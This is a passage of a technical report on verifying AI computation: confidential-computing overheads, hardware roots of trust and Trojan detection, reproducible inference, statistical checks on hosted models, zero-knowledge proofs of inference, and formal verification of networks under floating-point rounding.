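### Measured slowdowns

In tests, confidential mode has reduced a machine's throughput, the amount of work it completes per second, by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, studied an H100 that repeatedly swapped models in and out of memory. Asad and Grunseid tested a server with eight B200 accelerators,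 and NVIDIA tested its newer B300.

| Hardware | Model and load | Effect of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% less throughput; 21.8% longer wait for the first word | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% less throughput; 27.8% longer wait for the first word | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% less throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
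| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software, 1–32 requests at once | Less than 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software, 32 requests at once | 1.5% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, modified software, 32 requests at once | About 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
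| Eight B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | Each step 13% longer, or 24% longer with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less throughput | NVIDIA |

All the throughput percentages compare confidential mode with normal mode. Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, calculated by dividing by the slower figure, while Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report how much faster normal mode was. NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal performance, a loss of 2 per cent, but the average loss over its 14 published settings is 3.9 per cent.

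Most of the loss on a single B200 came from software. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the processor to the accelerator took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands for each step of its answer, so the delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. When a test program bundled all its commands into one, confidential mode made each step 1.04 times as long, compared with 2.41 times without bundling. The 34 to 39 per cent loss on Qwen3-8B had a related cause. The accelerator sat idle after every step while the latest output was copied back to the processor. Moving that copying to a separate task removed nearly all of the delay on a single accelerator.

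A different problem, slow data transfer to the accelerator, makes models slow to load in confidential mode. In one test on the B200 server, the transfer rate was 3.5 gigabytes a second in confidential mode, compared with 51.6 normally. At those rates, a 100-gigabyte model takes 29 seconds to load instead of 2, which helps explain the poor results when an accelerator keeps changing models.

Encrypting the traffic between accelerators reduces throughput, and better software cannot remove this loss. The loss is greatest for long questions with short answers, because the accelerators exchange a lot of data while reading the question. On eight B200s with inputs of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), it was 14.4 per cent for 256-token answers and 1.1 per cent for 2,048-token answers. A doctor who asks for a drug dose sends a long patient record and gets a short reply, so the hospital should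 plan for the higher figure. At that loss, its 16 servers would do the work of about 13.7. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity for a setup like theirs. However, they ran their tests with Secure Boot disabled, and the hospital should not accept a server in that state.

### Open and closed roots of trust

A hospital that accepts a signed report is trusting circuits and firmware that it has probably never examined. With NVIDIA's accelerators, it could not examine them fully. NVIDIA has published parts of its driver and its attestation tools, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the confidential-computing system remains closed. They had to reconstruct the design by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing them with patents. They still could not determine which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because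 a talk on the technology named one and the patents named the other. This uncertainty shows how little an outside assessor can confirm, although Gu and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to security, because the user has to trust both processors anyway.

The designs of OpenTitan and Caliptra, by contrast, are public. The non-profit company lowRISC coordinates OpenTitan, a complete design for a root-of-trust chip. OpenTitan's contributors also publish their verification methods and requirements for each stage of development, which *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites as references. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, a smaller block that manufacturers can build into a data-centre processor or accelerator.

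Publishing the design lets people independent of the manufacturer look for mistakes, which verifiability requires. But an accelerator that used Caliptra could still run closed firmware above it, so only the first part of the chain would be open to inspection. The manufacturer would also still issue the certificates that identify genuine chips. Inspecting the published design cannot confirm that the factory followed it.

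Closed designs keep some information from attackers, and large manufacturers can pay for extensive private reviews. A closed design from a reputable manufacturer may be enough for the hospital, which mainly wants protection from its hosting company. A government would find it much harder to accept one from a company in a rival state.

### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies what is running, but it cannot show that the measured code behaves well or is free of flaws. If the approved package contains a programming error that lets an outsider read patients' records, its reports will still match the reference values. Establishing that the chip did its arithmetic correctly, or where the machine is, requires other evidence.

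The measurements do help once someone has found a flaw. Gu and colleagues list security flaws researchers have found in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. The manufacturers have to fix these flaws with updates. The hospital can remove the old version from its approved list on the day it learns of the problem, and a server that has not installed the update will fail its next check. The hospital has to demand a new report from servers that are already running, because the one from start-up describes their old state.

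The hospital also depends on NVIDIA to make the chip, certify its key, sign its firmware, publish the reference values and provide the service that compares them. The hospital could run the comparison itself, which would protect it if NVIDIA's service failed or gave a wrong answer, but it would still have no defence if NVIDIA signed deceptive firmware.

In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers broke the guarantees of widely used secure enclaves. NVIDIA's white paper excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and attempts to cut off service from the threats that its confidential mode is meant to withstand. It promises protection against basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic on the connection between processor and accelerator. Gu and colleagues likewise exclude opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which they consider difficult and likely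 to destroy the chip.

This exclusion is a problem for a hospital that does not want to rely on the hosting company's word, because the company has physical access to its machines every day. Confidential computing can protect patients' records from the company's remote administrators, its other customers and network intruders. If the company might be willing to take its own servers apart, the hospital also needs physical safeguards, such as locked cabinets with seals that an independent inspector checks, or cameras that the company does not control. The list of 128 accelerator identities also limits the damage from an attack elsewhere, because reports signed with a key extracted from a machine in another data centre would not match any chip on the list.

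### Checking the design

All of this assumes that the chip contains the circuits its designers intended and no others. Someone could add a *hardware Trojan*, a malicious change that leaks a key or disables a check, during design or manufacturing. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) notes that most chip designers no longer own factories and depend on foreign ones. It also grades how severe the threat becomes when parties in the supply chain collude, since two could defeat a precaution that would stop either alone.

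Ordinary testing is poor at finding such changes because manufacturers check that a chip performs its intended functions, and a Trojan adds another one, perhaps triggered only by a rare signal. If a hidden circuit reacts to just one 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Engineers can check the design before manufacture. In simulation, they feed chosen inputs to a software model of the circuit and observe how it behaves. In formal verification, they try to prove that a property, such as "no program can read the identity key", holds for every possible input. A successful proof covers cases the simulations missed, but only for the properties engineers specified. Large chips are hard to check in full, so engineers often check the most sensitive blocks one at a time.

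In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test one module of the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator, a neural-network accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. The module receives requests to change the accelerator's settings and passes them to the right part of the chip. An automated system built on language models listed what needed protecting, described possible threats and wrote the tests. The system mainly examined whether the module checks that the sender of a request has permission to send it.

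The module made no such check. Each request has 50 bits (32 for data, 16 for the address and 2 for the type of operation), which leaves no room to identify the sender. The team simulated 31 requests and saw the module forward 30, including 29 that changed a setting and one that read a setting. The module also accepted the remaining request, but it went to an unused address whose output the team was not monitoring.

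Hasan and colleagues do not claim that any product is insecure, because another part of the chip may block unauthorised requests before they reach the module. They recommend adding such a barrier, putting the sender's identity in each request, or making the module refuse requests until something has authorised them. The maker of a camera unit that used this accelerator could check whether entertainment software on the same chip can reach the module. If it can, it might be able to change the settings of the braking network.

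The study also shows how publishing a design allows outside scrutiny, since a university team could examine this one without NVIDIA's help. It provides less evidence about automated checking, because the tests covered one fairly simple weakness in one module and included no comparison with human engineers. Simulating the design also cannot reveal anything that a factory added later.

### Checking the manufactured chip

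One way to protect a chip from a dishonest factory is to withhold part of the design from it. In *split manufacturing*, one factory makes the transistors and another adds the wiring that connects them. According to *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019), IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, promoted the idea because designers increasingly depended on outside factories. The paper proposes making the wiring act as a secret key, so that the transistors alone do not reveal what the circuit does.

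This scheme is meant to stop the first factory from working out the design. The paper treats Trojans added by an attacker who already has the full design as a separate problem. The scheme therefore conflicts with open roots of trust. If the hospital's accelerator used a published design, the factory could read it, and splitting production would lose much of its benefit.

Other defences try to leave no room for a Trojan, for example by filling empty space on the chip with working circuits. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) tested the defences of its time on more than 60 layouts of three open designs, using four Trojans that a factory could add. Every defence left the chip vulnerable to some degree, and some did not work at all. Those results are seven years old, but the subject is still far from settled. Cyberagentur's *OevIT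 Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a preliminary study for Germany's cybersecurity research agency, covers filler circuits, split manufacturing and disguised layouts. It also has a section on the fundamental problems of *logic locking*, in which a chip works correctly only after someone loads a secret key.

The alternative is to inspect finished chips by taking detailed images of them and comparing the images with the layout that the designer sent to the factory. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* points out that this requires a trustworthy layout and some reason for users to believe the inspector. Some inspections destroy the chip, so the inspector can examine only a sample and must infer the condition of the rest.

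Sampling is much better at detecting widespread changes than targeted ones. If 1 per cent of a batch of 10,000 chips carried a Trojan, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one chip carried a Trojan, the chance would be 3 per cent. An attacker who knew which chips were going to the hospital would need to alter only those, so the inspector should choose the sample after the factory delivers the batch and before anyone assigns the chips to customers.

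*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post on Flashbots' site, suggests slipping some altered chips into the batch. If the inspector misses them, a clean result for the rest is weak evidence that those chips are unaltered. The post also raises the problem of false accusations. A chip that has been cut up may be unable to produce a signature identifying it, so the factory could deny having made it. X-ray and infrared imaging could leave chips intact and allow inspectors to check every one, if the images were sharp enough to show a small change.

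### How much assurance each chip needs

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford survey, reviews the threats to chips from design through manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends combining several techniques and scaling the level of assurance to the harm a successful attack would do. Because manufacturers are reluctant to show outsiders how they work, it also proposes neutral verification authorities and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets.

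Grading makes sense because thorough inspection of every chip would be very expensive and most chips do not justify it. However, it is difficult to decide what counts as critical. A single camera chip can endanger only one car and the people near it, but a malicious change to the design would affect every car that uses the chip. The carmaker should therefore spend most of its money on checking the design and on sampling each batch for changes the factory might have made to every chip. The hospital has only 128 accelerators to check, but it cannot cut any of them up and is too small a customer to send inspectors into a factory. In practice, it would have to rely on a neutral authority like the one the survey proposes.

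A chip for checking an agreement between rival states needs the most assurance, because the attacker could be a government with influence over the factory. The separate guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne proposed would be easier to inspect than an accelerator. It does far less work, so its designers could keep it small and use an older manufacturing process with larger features. Each side could then image every part of it, choosing at random which copies to destroy in the process.

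## Checking that the stated computation was carried out

Attestation shows which model a server has loaded, but not whether the server calculated an answer correctly. To check that, a checker can repeat the calculation and compare the results, or ask the operator for a mathematical proof that the output follows from the input and the approved weights. Repeating the calculation takes at most about as much computing as the original answer did, but the checker needs the weights and a machine that can run them. Checking a proof requires neither, but generating one usually takes tens or hundreds of times as much computing as the answer did.

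Such checks are useful even when nobody is cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Moonshot AI compared companies hosting its Kimi K2 model, some matched the reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of how the model used software tools. At Anthropic, a bug that kept its models from choosing the most likely words went unnoticed for weeks. A hosting company may also have a motive to run a cheaper version of the model. *Quantisation*, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, saves memory and money but changes the answers slightly.

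### Why the same question can get different answers

A computer stores a floating-point number as a limited number of digits and a scale, so it has to round after most additions, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, while 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because numbers of that size are 8 apart in this format and the computer rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000.

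Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes differing results for the same request to changes in the size of the *batch*, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The batch grows and shrinks with demand. Engineers often blame the accelerator's many cores instead, because they may finish their work in a different order each time. But multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

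The answer a doctor gets can depend on how many other people are using the server, because batch size can affect how the software adds numbers. A large batch gives every core whole sums to calculate, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and then add their partial results. This can change the total. For example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 2, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic one core working from left to right gets 1. If two cores take half each, they get 100,000,000 and −100,000,000, which add up to 0.

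Most of these differences are tiny, but a language model generates one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones. Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the software set to choose the most likely token every time. The runs produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

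The laboratory then rewrote the *kernels*, the small programs that run on the accelerator, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 after some improvement. The matrix multiplications lost only about 20 per cent of their speed, and the laboratory attributed much of the remaining delay to code not yet optimised.

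Inference software now offers determinism as an option. Thinking Machines Lab published its kernels with an example for vLLM, a common open-source program for serving language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a similar program, that builds on those kernels. The hardware matters when a model is spread over several accelerators, because their partial sums must also be added in a fixed order. NVIDIA's NVLink switches can add these sums in transit, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that they do so deterministically on Blackwell systems, and on Hopper systems with version 12.8 or later of NVIDIA's CUDA software.

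Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only on the same type of chip with the same software versions, so a hospital that wants exact reruns should specify both in its contract. Exact reruns are easier with the camera unit because it processes one frame at a time and its designer can fix the order of every operation in advance. A crash investigator with the stored images, the weights and a second unit could expect to reproduce the outputs exactly.

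### Checks that tolerate small differences

A checker that uses a different type of accelerator can't require an exact match, because different accelerators may round differently. It needs a way to distinguish harmless rounding differences from differences caused by a changed model.

One method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), compares *activations*, the values a network calculates on the way to its output. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the last layer produces 4,096 of them for each token. The operator saves only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects small activations more, because they often result from two large numbers almost cancelling. At the 2,048th token of 2,000 test answers, the scale matched exactly for 99.5 per cent of the top 128 values, compared with 91.5 per cent of all 4,096. TOPLOC packs the saved values and their positions into a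 polynomial that takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, whereas saving all 4,096 activations for each token would take 262 kilobytes.

The checker runs the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the same 128 values. It rejects the answer if the scale differs for more than 38 of them, or if the digits differ too much on average. In tests with two types of GPU and several versions of the software, the scale differed for at most 28 values when the operator was honest. It differed for at least 67 when the operator added a hidden instruction to the prompt, and for at least 125 when the operator used a different model.

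TOPLOC therefore had no false alarms and missed nothing in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds partly from the same results, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new hardware. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was also narrow, and using 8-bit arithmetic is one of the likelier ways for a hosting company to save money. A match also shows only that the approved model processed the text, so a cheaper model might still have written it.

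Karvonen and colleagues address that last weakness by checking how the model chose each token. A language model gives every candidate token a score, and the software usually adds some random noise before picking the highest total:

total = score + temperature × noise

The *temperature* setting controls how much the noise matters. The noise comes from a random-number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or *seed*. If the hospital and the hosting company use the same seed, the hospital can work out which token the approved model should have chosen. If the company's token is different, the hospital measures how far that token's total falls below the expected token's total. Suppose the hospital calculates a total of 9.31 for "mg" and 9.30 for "milligrams", and the company's answer has "milligrams". Rounding could easily explain a gap of 0.01, but it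 would be a poor explanation for a gap of 5.

This method, Token-DiFR, requires the company to store only the text and the seed. Honest runs matched exactly on over 98 per cent of tokens, but not all, so the evidence has to build up over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, where 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered output and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

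A second version, Activation-DiFR, uses random projections to compress activations to a few numbers, then compares them. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. In the hardest test, where the two sides used different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. Like TOPLOC, it cannot identify which model wrote the text.

Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide which setups to count as honest. When they ran one of their models in a different but legitimate inference program, it differed from the reference about as much as it did with its working memory stored in 8 bits. They left that program out of the honest group for their main results. When the honest group included several types of GPU, the basic Token-DiFR score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on the same model. A hospital would also have to decide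 which setups to count as honest, so its contract should list the acceptable software and chips.

All of these checks require the weights, and the checker also sees the question and the answer. If the hospital leaves the checking to the model's supplier, the supplier will see patients' records unless the checking is done inside a confidential virtual machine.

### How many answers to check

Checking is faster than generating, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput gain at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of strangers' computers, reports that TOPLOC checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation. The project could reduce the amount of checking further by testing only a random selection of each contributor's work, and it penalised contributors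 whose work failed the checks.

If a company alters a fraction *f* of its answers and the hospital checks *n* at random, the probability that the hospital picks at least one altered answer is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the company alters 1 per cent of its answers, the hospital has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them by checking 300, just as when sampling chips from a factory. If the company alters one answer in 1,000, the hospital needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The total number of answers makes little difference as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sampling will therefore catch a quantised model or a faulty setting, which affects many answers, but will probably miss a single altered answer.

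The formula assumes that the company cannot predict which answers the hospital will check, so the company should hand over its records before the hospital draws the sample. The formula also assumes that every check on an altered answer succeeds. If only half succeed, the effective fraction falls to 0.5 per cent and the probability to 78 per cent. A short answer may also contain too few tokens for Token-DiFR to judge, so the hospital might have to combine several answers into one check.

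With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, 300 checks would produce about three false alarms, roughly as many as the altered answers they would find. The hospital could run a statistical check on the whole sample, then exactly rerun any answers it flags, using the same type of chip and batch-invariant kernels, to remove false alarms caused by rounding.

### How a proof of inference works

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For a hosted model, the statement is that a particular set of weights produced a given answer to a given question. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main building blocks.

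The operator starts with a *commitment* to the weights. In one common method, it encodes the weights, hashes them in blocks, and then hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any weight would change this final hash. The operator can later *open* the commitment by revealing a chosen value and showing that it is consistent with the hash. The operator needs to commit only once. The hospital compares the commitment with the one for the model it approved.

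Next, the operator translates the network into equations between whole numbers. Multiplying inputs by weights is already simple arithmetic. For functions such as exponentials, the operator uses a table of every permitted input and output, and proves that each pair it used is in the table. The equations use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. A false result can therefore pass the check, because 103 and 2 are equal modulo 101. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion and adds limits that keep the quantities in each equation too small to wrap.

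Most of a network's work consists of long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* lets the operator prove a sum to a checker who doesn't add up the terms. For example, suppose the operator claims that the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. It treats them as the values of a function at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1):

f(x, y) = 3(1 − x)(1 − y) + (1 − x)y + 4x(1 − y) + 2xy

1. The operator sends the formula 4 + 2x, which it claims equals f(x, 0) + f(x, 1). The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 4 + 6 = 10, as claimed.
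2. The checker picks a random value for x, say 5. The formula gives 14, so the operator now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 14.
3. The operator sends 8 − 2y, which it claims equals f(5, y). The checker tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 8 + 6 = 14.
4. The checker picks a random value for y, say 7, and the formula gives −6. The operator opens its commitment to show that f(5, 7) really is −6.

If the operator had claimed a total of 11, it would have needed a false formula in the first step, such as 5 + x. This agrees with the true formula only at x = 1. At x = 5 it gives 10 instead of 14, so the operator would have to defend another false value, which the opening at the end would almost certainly expose. Solberg's system draws its random values from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a lucky guess is very unlikely. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes only 30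 rounds.

The operator usually derives the random values from a hash of its own earlier messages. It can then produce the whole proof without the hospital's involvement, and the hospital can verify it at any time.

### The models that provers can handle

Proving has become much faster since zkLLM, a system from 2024. The figures below for Sable and FlashProve come from Solberg, and the rest come from Xia and colleagues. They are only roughly comparable because the hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. FlashProve is Anthropic's system, but its figures here come from the developer of a rival system. The figures for Attestable come from a company blog post that was not peer reviewed.

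| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | One A100 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute | 13–18 MB | Processors only (speed) |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.4–7.9 MiB | One H100 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | One RTX PRO 6000 |
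| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion (16.15 billion used per token) | About 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | One H100 |

Some older estimates overstated the already long time needed to produce proofs. Ong and colleagues multiplied 986 seconds by 2,000 and concluded that zkLLM would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer. But the 986 seconds were for committing to the model's weights, which the operator does once, and a single zkLLM proof covers 2,048 tokens.

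The two newest systems, Sable and FlashProve, prove different things. A Sable proof covers every token in the answer, the random choices and the point at which the answer stopped. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow a stretch of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional mode checks every token of an answer, but less strictly, and it still passes an answer that the operator has cut short. That would matter to the hospital if the missing part were a warning about a drug. FlashProve hides the model's weights, but Sable does not, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

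Generating a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If the hospital's doctors asked 10,000 questions of that length a day, proving every answer would keep 11 GPUs busy, cost about $640 a day and produce 1.4 terabytes of proofs daily. Checking each proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. After two days, the supplier of a closed model would have reason to worry about its weights.

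The proof also applies to a slightly different model from the original, because Solberg replaced floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 and the original agreed on the most likely token at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The hospital would have to test and approve the whole-number version, and the hosting company would have to answer questions with it. Whole numbers also make exact reruns easier, because the order in which they are added doesn't affect the result.

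None of the full proofs in these comparisons covers a model that uses more than about 32 billion parameters for each token, or an input longer than 16,384 tokens. Sable took 398 seconds for an input of that length. Larger models that use all their parameters for every token therefore remain out of practical reach, as do very long patient records. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), lengthening the sequence from 4 to 32 tokens made proving take about 1.8 times as long, a much larger effect than changing the number of bits per weight. Training is even harder to prove. Xia and colleagues found that proving a single step of a limited form of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as the step itself.

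Proving only part of the calculation makes it possible to check larger models. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a network's layers and reaches Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, though it reports only one run at that size. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the operator commit to its activations and open only those along a sampled path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for zkLLM to prove a 7-billion-parameter model. These methods lack the near-certainty of a full proof, and the sampling formula applies to them again. *NanoZK* (2026) instead covers the full calculation with a separate proof for each layer, so that many machines can work at the same time.

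### Chips designed for proving

Accelerators are poorly suited to generating proofs because they are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while provers need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. A prover must also account for every intermediate value. Solberg counts about 600 billion of these values for a 16,384-token input. They don't fit in the memory of the GPU or the host computer, so Sable works through the model one layer at a time.

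Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs for faster proving on GPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom chips. The reported speeds were often tens or hundreds of times those of ordinary processors, but usually for only one part of the work. One GPU design made sumcheck 7.96 times faster but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster. A design for a reprogrammable chip made commitments up to 264 times faster and the whole proof 3.85 times faster. The steps that are not accelerated limit the overall gain. If sumcheck takes 40 per cent of the time and becomes eight times faster, the total time falls by 35 per cent, which makes the whole proof about 1.5 times faster.

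Only three of the 20 teams tested their designs on a neural network, and all three used convolutional networks, an older type mostly used for images. None of the designs reuses the commitment to a model's weights from one question to the next, although the weights stay the same for every question the hospital asks.

Proof methods also change quickly, so a chip built for one may be out of date before it goes on sale. *zkPHIRE* (2025) addresses this with a programmable design that can run sumcheck on many kinds of equation. On workloads other than language models, the design is reportedly 1,486 times as fast as an ordinary processor and, in a more useful comparison, about 12 times as fast as the best earlier custom design of the same chip area.

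For now, better software on ordinary GPUs looks like the safer investment. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though it ran on a newer GPU. Memory is especially important when choosing a machine for proving. In tests by Xia and colleagues, one fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model was too large for a 40-gigabyte GPU but finished on an 80-gigabyte one. FlashProve also needs about 260 gigabytes of memory in the host computer.

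### Choosing a method

The hospital has a copy of an approved model and mainly wants to catch a hosting company that quietly changes it. Random statistical checks, with exact reruns of suspicious answers, would do this with little extra computation. Proofs make more sense when the checker isn't allowed to see the weights, or when the parties don't trust each other's machines, as when rival states check compliance with a treaty. The camera unit can't wait for a proof before it brakes, and after a crash an investigator can replay the frames instead.

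Users still have to check what a proof covers. Xia and colleagues warn that an operator can commit to weights that make a large network behave like a much smaller one and still produce valid proofs. This is another reason to compare the commitment with a tested model's. Proof software can also fail to prove what its users think it does. In the version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues measured, the code did not tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after they changed the weights.

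| Method | Cost | Secrecy | Trust required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun | At most one extra run per checked answer; batch-invariant kernels made all answers take about 60 per cent longer in one test | The checker sees the weights, question and answer | The checker's own machine, with the same type of chip and software as the operator's |
| Statistical check | One fast pass per checked answer; storage from nothing to about 32 bytes per token in the tests above | The checker sees the weights, question and answer | The checker's own machine, and thresholds set from honest runs |
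| Proof | 41 to 50 times the time of inference with Sable, and more with older systems; the checker needs seconds | A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights; Sable's proofs gradually reveal them | The cryptography, the proving and checking software, and a commitment that matches the approved weights |

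## Proving properties of a network as the chip computes it

A proof of inference shows that an approved network produced a given answer, but not that the answer was acceptable. Formal verification proves that for every input in a stated set, including inputs the network has not yet received, the output stays in another stated set. For the camera unit, the inputs might be all images that differ from one photograph of a pedestrian by at most 2 brightness steps out of 255 in each pixel value, and the permitted outputs might be those that rank "pedestrian" highest. Testing could never cover all these images, because even if only 100 pixel values could change, with five possible settings each, there would be about 8 × 10⁶⁹ of them.

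A verification tool either proves the property, finds a *counterexample* (an input that breaks it), or runs out of time. A tool is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method replaces each number in the network with a range. Take a neuron that calculates y = max(0, 2a − b), where a and b each lie between 0 and 1:

1. 2a lies between 0 and 2.
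2. −b lies between −1 and 0.
3. Their sum lies between −1 and 2.
4. Replacing negative values with 0 leaves y between 0 and 2.

Repeating these steps for each layer gives limits on the network's output. These limits always contain every possible output, but they can be much wider than necessary. Suppose the next neuron calculates z = y − 2a. Interval arithmetic puts z between −2 and 2, because it treats y and a as unrelated. The true range of z is −1 to 0, but the method cannot prove that z never exceeds 0.5, because its upper limit is 2.

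A tool can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases. If 2a is at least b, then y = 2a − b and z = −b, which lies between −1 and 0. If 2a is less than b, then y = 0 and z = −2a, which also lies between −1 and 0 because b is at most 1. The claim therefore holds.

Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases to check, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an exact tool whose running time grows exponentially in this way. The best current tools track how neurons depend on each other, which gives tighter limits, and split cases only when those limits are too loose.

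### When rounding breaks a proof

Suppose a tool proves that the camera network's braking score never exceeds 0.499 for a set of images of empty road, and the unit triggers braking at 0.500. The proof is correct for exact real-number arithmetic, but the chip rounds its results. If rounding can add 0.004, the score could reach 0.503 and the car could brake unnecessarily.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many published safety proofs. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved that a tool can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic and still be wrong about the output of the deployed network. Every tool they tested wrongly approved networks that the researchers had designed to behave differently on particular hardware or software. Running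 a tool at higher precision would not help, because it would approximate exact arithmetic more closely but still not model the chip's rounding.

Interval arithmetic can account for rounding error by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. But this covers only the precision and order of additions that the verification tool used, and the chip may use a different precision or order.

A hardware designer can deal with this in three ways:

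- **Fix the order and precision of every operation**, and have the tool follow them exactly. This suits the camera chip better than a shared server, where the order can change with the number of users.
- **Leave a margin.** If rounding can never add more than 0.004, a proof that the ideal score stays below 0.495 is enough. The engineer has to prove the 0.004 as well, since the largest error seen in tests may not be the largest possible.
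- **Use whole numbers**, which avoid most of the problem.

The first option requires details that the usual file formats leave out. ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, lists a network's operations but doesn't fully specify how a machine should carry them out. Some researchers therefore write the network as a C program and verify the program.

### Bit-exact verification of quantised networks

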